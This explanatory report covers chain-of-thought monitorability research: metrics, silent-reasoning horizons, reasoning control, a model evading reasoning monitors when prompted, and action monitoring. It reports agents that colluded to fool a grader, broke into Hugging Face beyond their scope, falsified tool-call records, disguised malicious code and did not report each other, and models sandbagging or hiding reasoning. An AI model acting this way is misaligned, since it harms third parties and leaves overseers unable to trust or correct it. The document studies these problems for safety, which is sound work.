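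A monitor can fail because it misreads a model's reasoning or because the reasoning doesn't show what influenced the answer. Two of OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5, both using health questions, show why the difference matters. The monitor did worse on both than it had with earlier models. In one test, the model considered an answer and seemed to reject it, but the monitor misread it as the model's final choice and raised a false alarm. In the other, the model wrote warily about a patient's own diagnosis, often wondering whether it was a trap, and did not visibly use it as evidence. Yet it chose that diagnosis more often when the patient had suggested it. OpenAI attributes this to lower faithfulness. A better monitor could fix the misreading, although changing the monitor's instructions helped only a little. It would have much more trouble detecting an influence that the text gives no sign of.

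OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, and considers complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and possibly impossible to measure. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish faithfulness tests as well as detection rates. There is a good case for publishing both, because a detection rate covers only the misbehaviour that testers chose to test for, while some faithfulness tests can reveal a problem nobody anticipated. For instance, researchers can reword a model's reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether the model still gets the right answer. If it does worse, the original wording probably carried information that a reader would miss.

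### The 2025 position paper

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with about forty other researchers, including staff at the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argued that reasoning monitors were imperfect but worth using alongside other methods, since interpretability was not yet reliable enough to oversee agents. They also thought developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor reasoning through ordinary decisions about how to build and train models.

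More reinforcement learning could make reasoning less readable, because it rewards correct answers and does little to keep a model's writing humanlike. New designs could let a model reason at length in its internal state without writing out each step. A model with information about the monitor might also deliberately hide its reasoning.

Developers could also make the reasoning less useful for monitoring by training it directly, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive. OpenAI had already tested a version of this by reducing an agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. The monitor read only the reasoning. One that also saw the agent's actions would have caught some of that cheating, so the result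 exaggerates how much such a monitor would miss.

Indirect pressure on the reasoning is harder to avoid. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Even sensible use of a monitor can have this effect. If developers fix every loophole the monitor finds and then train again, the remaining loopholes are the ones it missed.

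The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in their system cards, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might release an earlier version of the model. The paper acknowledged that directly training the reasoning might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. It made no recommendation about showing reasoning to users, because public embarrassment could push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

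Developers have followed the first two requests in part. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information about monitorability in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. Each kind had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five, and their methods differed, which made the results hard to compare. The request about release decisions has had less visible effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that it was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough.

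### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI answered the call for tests in December 2025 with a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises it. The study introduced 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments, or task settings. The evaluations measure how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, in one of three ways:

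- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the result that researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

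Some evaluations involve misbehaviour such as cheating, bias or excessive agreement with the user, and others involve ordinary problem-solving.

OpenAI scores the results with a metric called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the true positive rate. TNR is the true negative rate, the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. It equals one minus the false positive rate. The table includes the two alarm settings from the invented company in the first section.

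| Monitor | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Company's sensitive setting | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Company's strict setting | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything or nothing. Random guessing cannot score above 0.25. But the metric does not account for how rare misbehaviour is. The company's sensitive setting scores much higher, even though a much larger share of its alarms are false. The metric is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether a monitor is good enough for a particular job.

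Intervention tests need an extra calculation because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint changed. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted answers, its true positive rate is 60/75, or 0.8.

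### What OpenAI found in late 2025

OpenAI studied models up to GPT-5, well before Astra, and found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading a model's reasoning worked much better than seeing only its actions and answers. One clear exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

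Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI also got more reasoning from a model by asking it a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while its earlier reasoning was still available to it. The monitor improved more when it could read the model's new reasoning than when it saw only the reply, which suggests that models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, though OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

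In the two large reinforcement learning runs OpenAI examined, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. This suggests that the amount of reinforcement learning used at the time did little harm to monitorability, but two runs by one company cannot show what would happen with much more.

The results on model size are more worrying. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It varied how long each model reasoned so that it could compare their monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

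A company using a large model at a low reasoning setting can use more compute either to let that model reason for longer or to switch to a smaller model that reasons for much longer. The smaller model is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Every request would need the extra compute, and users might have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

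Larger monitors also generally did better at predicting GPT-5's behaviour, and monitors that could reason improved when they reasoned for longer. In tests on a smaller model, o4-mini, monitors improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Overseers who supervise a strong system with a weaker monitor can therefore use additional compute to improve their monitoring.

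In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released the code for computing g-mean² and most of the tests, leaving out some that used private or restricted data. They also corrected a statistical problem. The original study had estimated a hint's effect from a limited number of answers, so a hint with no effect would appear to have a positive one about half the time. The new method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint has an effect worth measuring and the rest to calculate the score.

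The correction explained an apparent drop in monitorability late in one reinforcement learning run. The test was for sandbagging, which the model had mostly stopped doing by that stage, so the monitor scored poorly for failing to detect something that was rarely there. Under the new method, the later results are too unreliable to report. Other tests will have the same problem if models misbehave less often, because there will be fewer cases to detect.

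Other developers can now run the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash and finds the two equal on the process tests. Beam's developers used the same monitor for both models, so the comparison is fair. Scores from companies that use different monitors are harder to compare, because g-mean² rises with both the monitor's skill and the clarity of the model's reasoning.

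## How models come to need less written reasoning and to control more of it

Reasoning monitors depend on models needing to write out hard reasoning and habitually writing out easier reasoning too. Both the need and the habit weakened during 2026. Researchers track the need with the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts without writing any reasoning. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Researchers also measure CoT controllability, which is how far a model can shape or omit parts of its written reasoning when told to.

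### Measuring silent reasoning

To measure a no-CoT horizon, researchers make a model answer each question immediately, often in a single token. They estimate how long a skilled person would take to answer the same question and correct the model's score for lucky guesses. They then fit a curve like METR's to the results. A model that answers in one token has only a single pass through its layers to work out the answer, and none of that computation appears in the text a monitor reads.

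The horizon measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but the model may still write some of that reasoning down. A model that plans silently still has to act, and its actions may reveal the plan. Human time is also an inconsistent measure of difficulty for a model, since people are slow at arithmetic that a network might do in a few layers. And because most of the questions are self-contained puzzles, a ten-minute horizon doesn't mean that a model could silently plan sabotage that would take a person ten minutes to plan.

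### *Think Fast* and the jump to Astra

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, measured the horizon on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. It found that the horizon had doubled about once a year, and it estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Based on data from 2019 to April 2026, it forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

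OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the same authors tested it within days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports their results on 37 benchmarks, most of which require only a very short answer. The table shows some of the scores, all achieved without written reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
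| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The median gain across all 37 benchmarks was 12 percentage points. Many of the largest gains came on tasks that require a series of steps, each depending on the last, which is where models were supposed to need written reasoning most.

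These scores were hard to convert into a horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve can only locate the 50% point if the model fails enough of the longer tasks, and the test set had too few long ones. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit on the confidence interval. The authors then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Dropping the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those were the tests on which Astra did best. The authors settled on 15 to 40 minutes as the likely range.

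The result depends heavily on the number of imaginary tests. The estimate is about 1.1 hours with one imaginary test instead of ten, and 16 minutes with twenty. A reader asked what evidence justified the zeros. The authors replied that Astra does badly on much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail some very long tasks, but conceded that their method was "not super principled".

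A single number also doesn't show how much Astra's horizon varies by skill. On the benchmarks that gave a usable result, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. With the imaginary tests included, the task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half. So Astra can sometimes silently do work that would take a human half an hour, but it can't reliably do more than a minute or two's worth.

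An agent may still get more out of silent reasoning than these figures suggest because, as one commenter pointed out, it can reason silently again at every step of a long task. Another commenter thought that if AI companies were moderately competent, 15 to 60 minutes would be too little for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but doubted that the companies were that competent.

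### How far above the trend?

Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes log₂(15/3) ≈ 2.3 doublings, and going from 3 to 40 takes 3.7. The data behind the forecast ended in April 2026, five months before Astra's release. At one doubling a year, the best models should have gained about 0.4 doublings in that time and reached 4 minutes. Astra instead made two to four years' worth of progress at that rate. It passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early, and it may already have reached the level forecast for 2030.

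The starting point is also uncertain. GPT-5.5's interval extended to 62 minutes, so the statistics alone do not rule out a much smaller jump. But the two models took nearly the same tests, and a rise from 1% to 55% on one test is hard to attribute to noise.

A trend line based on the progress of models with broadly similar designs can fail without warning when developers change the design. OpenAI reportedly changed Astra's design, although the company denies that this accounts for much of the decline in monitorability. If the denial is right, the forecast missed something other than architecture. One model is also not enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has jumped once and will now resume its old pace. A developer who had planned in June to replace its reasoning monitors by 2028 would have been relying on a forecast that failed in three months. Measuring each new model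 before relying on its written reasoning is safer.

AISI's results, which use only competition maths, support the same conclusion. For Astra's release, it measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise of 3.1 doublings. These times are estimates of how long the problems take students who are strong at competition maths. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for any model AISI had tested before it, or 2.7 doublings. The *Think Fast* team got about 24 minutes on its own maths benchmark, with an interval from 17 to 41, so the two groups roughly agree. AISI warned in September that its figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which could also affect the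 *Think Fast* maths result.

*Think Fast* also tested the effect of adding meaningless text to the questions. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 percentage points. A model can apparently use extra tokens to do more computation even when a reader can learn nothing from them. The effect was small or absent on most of the other tests, and on one test of strategic reasoning the extra text lowered the score.

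### Measuring control over written reasoning

A model that still needs written reasoning might word it to hide what it is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. Controllability is the share of cases in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

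The 13 models tested then scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't follow an instruction to reason in lowercase probably can't leave a plan out of its reasoning either.

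This test is also only a proxy, because it measures obedience to a user's instruction, while the danger is that a model will hide its reasoning to pursue a goal of its own. The test covers a narrow set of instructions, so it could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to do this. Low controllability also doesn't guarantee that reasoning is informative, since a model may leave things out unintentionally.

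Six months later, OpenAI's system card for Astra reported a very different result. It compared models on reasoning of similar length, because longer reasoning is harder to control. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own test, Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 discussed the odd instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. It could obey only because it could find the answer without writing about it, so the abilities to answer without written reasoning and to control written reasoning reinforce each other.

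凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's finding applies only to models it explicitly told to leave something out, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

### What happened when OpenAI monitored Astra

OpenAI also tested monitorability directly, using the evaluations it had introduced in 2025 and a GPT-5.6 Sol monitor. At most reasoning lengths, the monitor did worse when it saw only Astra's reasoning than when it saw only Sol's. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was often very short or empty, and left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed.

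On two tests, Astra's written reasoning did not give a clear account of its behavior. In one, a patient's own opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. In the other, which used impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol had more openly called it bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions did better than one that read only the reasoning, but it still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

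In another set of tests, OpenAI encouraged models to evade the monitor. Astra rarely attacked the decoy system unprompted, so OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack.

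When OpenAI asked Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, mentioning a reasoning monitor made little difference, but telling Astra to evade the monitor greatly reduced detection. The monitor then caught Astra on less than 11% of the questions where it underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write out. OpenAI gave it maths problems that required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor checking for unrelated maths always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can evade reasoning monitors mostly on tasks that need no written reasoning.

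*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, argues that this inference goes too far, because a task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks suspicious. Someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train schedules and leaving out the plot. The maths test can't settle whether the required reasoning has to look suspicious, because the monitor knew what to look for and every useful note was itself evidence of the secret task. A sabotage task whose working notes look like ordinary programming would be a better test.

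OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Weaker monitoring could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour about half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for serious actions the monitor can see, so part of the improvement is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

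### Four influences on monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect no-CoT ability (what models can do without written reasoning) and controllability (how well they can control what they write in their reasoning). Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased no-CoT ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The paper calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

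It judged pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs are also discussing as a way to pace development:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

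Lower perplexity plausibly leads to more silent reasoning. To predict the number that follows an equals sign, for example, a model has to work out the sum in a single pass. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for computing without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity and silent reasoning consistently go together, and asks every leading lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons. The evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too. If the link is causal, developers can't avoid it just by being careful with the reasoning text, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity.

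Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's March study. That study reported that controllability fell as models received more reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one open model with 7 billion weights. OpenAI noted that its earlier models had not shown the rise seen in Astra.

The two results can both be true, since the November study's claim is only that reinforcement learning *can* increase control. One difference is that the small model practised mathematics, whereas models like Astra also use tools and exchange messages during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that modern models' reasoning increasingly blends with communication that developers have to supervise, which blurs the boundary between reasoning they leave alone and text they reward or penalise. A model that learns to control its messages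 might also learn to control its reasoning.

Some of the fall in March may also have come from length, because training on maths often makes models reason for longer, and longer reasoning is harder to control. Length would not explain Astra's rise, because OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. OpenAI also found that control rises with no-CoT ability across several generations of its models. A model that no longer needs its written reasoning to solve a problem is freer to write something else. These explanations fit the evidence, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

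Developers can also accidentally put pressure on written reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's reasoning directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* is less confident of this and notes that Anthropic has reported training on its models' reasoning by mistake. It suggests that this mistake may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. It adds that training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, from which a model could learn that its own reasoning is likely to be read.

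### The dispute over looped computation

Just before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. For example, a 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers three times does 100 layers of work in sequence. This lets it carry out a longer chain of steps before it has to write anything.

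The report said that the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI. Outside the company, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought the technique might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He accepted that Astra probably used only a little looping, but he mainly worried that OpenAI would add more until the model did nearly all its reasoning internally. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

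Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that reasoning monitors were becoming less reliable but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. Some critics were reassured. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the original report very bad if true, but now described the increase in depth as minor. Others had already thought the alarm excessive, because a small amount of looping has much the same effect as adding layers.

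OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the wider principle matters. Tomek Korbak, who worked on its monitorability research, said that the day a leading lab trained a large model nobody could monitor would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that it had not yet come. Joshua Achiam thought written reasoning had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that nobody should build a strategy on it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing is ready to replace it. Achiam may be right about the long term, but Shavit's point is more relevant to the models companies are releasing now.

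Pachocki's reply only partly answers the question, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and does not cover how Astra's depth compares with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose no-CoT horizon was about a ninth as long as Astra's. OpenAI writes in the system card that it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in *controllability*. But extra depth would be expected to improve silent reasoning, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes do improve it. A fair test would compare Astra with a model trained in the same way but without the loops.

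*Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that greater capability alone would have given Astra a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, and concludes that something else must account for the rest. That estimate extends the old trend, which may have been wrong. But the commentary is right that the cause matters. If looping caused much of the decline, OpenAI could remove the looping. If general capability caused it, as OpenAI believes, any lab that builds an equally capable model should expect a similar decline, whatever design it chooses.

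### Training models to be monitorable again

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. The obvious method, rewarding reasoning that a monitor likes, risks teaching a model to fool the monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that involves no monitor and no labelled examples of misbehaviour. It rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output, measured by mutual information:

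I(C; Y) = E[log₂(p(y | c) / p(y))]

In this formula, c is the reasoning, y is the output, and E is the average over many cases. The output has probability p(y) before anyone reads the reasoning and p(y | c) afterwards. If the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 20% to 80%, that case contributes log₂(4), or 2 bits. Reasoning about sunlight on a desk does not change the probability, so it contributes 0 bits.

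Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. One had learnt to compress its reasoning, one to hide things from a monitor, and one had been trained on specially written documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models that had not been degraded, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

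However, reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing what led to it, and the reward does not correct for this. If a patient's opinion sways the model's diagnosis and the model writes a convincing medical case for it, a reader can predict the diagnosis from the reasoning but cannot see the patient's influence. Astra still failed in this way, among others, when it reasoned at length. The method also trains the reasoning directly, which the 2025 position paper advised developers to treat with caution, although training without a monitor removes the most obvious incentive to deceive one.

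Training of this kind can make a model more likely to write down what it is doing, but it doesn't restore the model's need to do so. Asking a model to be more open may not work either. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be more monitorable on coding tasks, the monitor didn't catch more of its cheating, though prompting it to be less monitorable reduced detection.

Companies can also require longer reasoning, which closed much of the gap between Astra and Sol in the ordinary tests but uses more compute and slows answers. OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. It is investigating whether future training runs can reverse the rise in controllability and whether monitors that read activations could do some of the monitoring, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will succeed. It also says it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a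 certain limit, which the system card does not specify, without new ways to show that a model stays aligned in unfamiliar situations.

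## Monitoring actions with a weaker overseer

If an agent leaves its plans out of its written reasoning, overseers can still monitor its actions. An action-only monitor reads the agent's tool calls and their results, such as commands, file changes and error messages. It has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones without knowing why the agent took them, and it may be less capable than the agent.

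### What actions reveal

Some actions are incriminating regardless of the agent's reasons. An agent that is supposed to fix a web page has no good reason to delete security logs or use a stranger's password. The model that tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure from an outside service revealed its misbehavior through this kind of action.

Other actions are harmful only in combination. An agent might read a customer table to write a report, compress a large file to save space, and upload a file to a storage service. Each step is routine, but together they could be used to steal customer data.

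A monitor that considers the whole run can combine weak evidence from many steps. Suppose each step is 1.5 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. One such step is very weak evidence, but twenty independent ones are about 3,300 times as likely in a harmful run (1.5^20). But if only 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, those twenty steps raise the probability of harm to just 3%. A single sentence of reasoning about getting the data out unnoticed would be much stronger evidence.

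Timing makes this harder. To block harm in time, a monitor often has to judge the early steps before the later ones have happened.

Action monitoring provides a minimum level of oversight when written reasoning is uninformative, but it does not replace reading the reasoning where that still works. That minimum may be falling. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported that recent models told to escape weakly secured test environments more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Refusals can affect such comparisons, because a model that refuses to attempt the escape has no chance to evade the monitor.

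### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in environments designed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

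Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks as intended, and worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

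A monitor that saw only actions would have had trouble with the early steps. Creating a folder in a software store looks harmless, but the agents were using folder names as messages. Later steps, such as using other people's login credentials, were incriminating on their own. Some agents gave their actions innocent labels, such as describing malicious code as a temporary diagnostic. The agents were much more candid in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

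The agents also tampered with the evidence that an action-only monitor relies on. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran or the output was fake. All the cases METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR could not rule out subtler cases, and its automated search missed some tampering that the researchers found in other ways.

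By contrast, the agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that the agents may not have learnt to account for graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. Future models may account for this.

Nor did the agents report each other. METR's search found between three and six that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

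### Alerts that did not stop the attack

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert from OpenAI's security tools led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July.

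OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also tested a model that reviews tool calls requiring special permission before they execute. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. These results are encouraging for action monitoring, but OpenAI ran the tests on an incident it already understood, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

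The June alert also shows that detection is not enough, because staff knew that agents were misusing the software store and the test continued. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

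When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customers' use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". It relies mainly on the model's alignment and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measuring how well AI monitors perform could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. These measurements can include how performance changes when the agent is more capable than its monitor. A company's newest model will often be more capable than the model monitoring it, as Astra was when OpenAI tested it with a Sol monitor.

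### Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger system?

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposals that include having two models debate in front of a judge and having a model criticise its own work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

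They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's opponent has a higher rating, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. With no gap, the chance is 1/2, or 50%. At 400 points it is 1/11, or 9.1%, and at 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1%. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

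The formula needs ratings specific to the game, and general ability may not translate directly into skill at overseeing or evading oversight. Engels and colleagues took 14 models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had the models play each other in four games and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | How overseers changed with general ability | How opponents changed |
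|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | Improved quickly | Improved more slowly |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Improved | Little change |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Barely improved | Improved quickly |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Improved | Little change |

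Each rating was expected to stay flat while a model was too weak to play properly, rise as its general ability improved, and level off once it played as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game, where models wrote programs to play for them, roughly followed this pattern.

The measured curves depart from the basic calculation because of their slopes and starting points. If the overseer stays the same and its opponent gets stronger, the gap in the game is

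game gap = s × general gap − h

Here, s is the number of game points the opponent gains for each point of general ability, and h is the overseer's advantage when the two have equal general ability. The next table uses invented values to show how much s and h matter.

| | General gap of 0 | General gap of 400 | General gap of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula (s = 1, h = 0) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
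| General ability helps the opponent half as much (s = 0.5) | 50% | 24% | 9.1% |
| General ability helps the opponent twice as much (s = 2) | 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Overseer has a 200-point head start (h = 200) | 76% | 24% | 3.1% |

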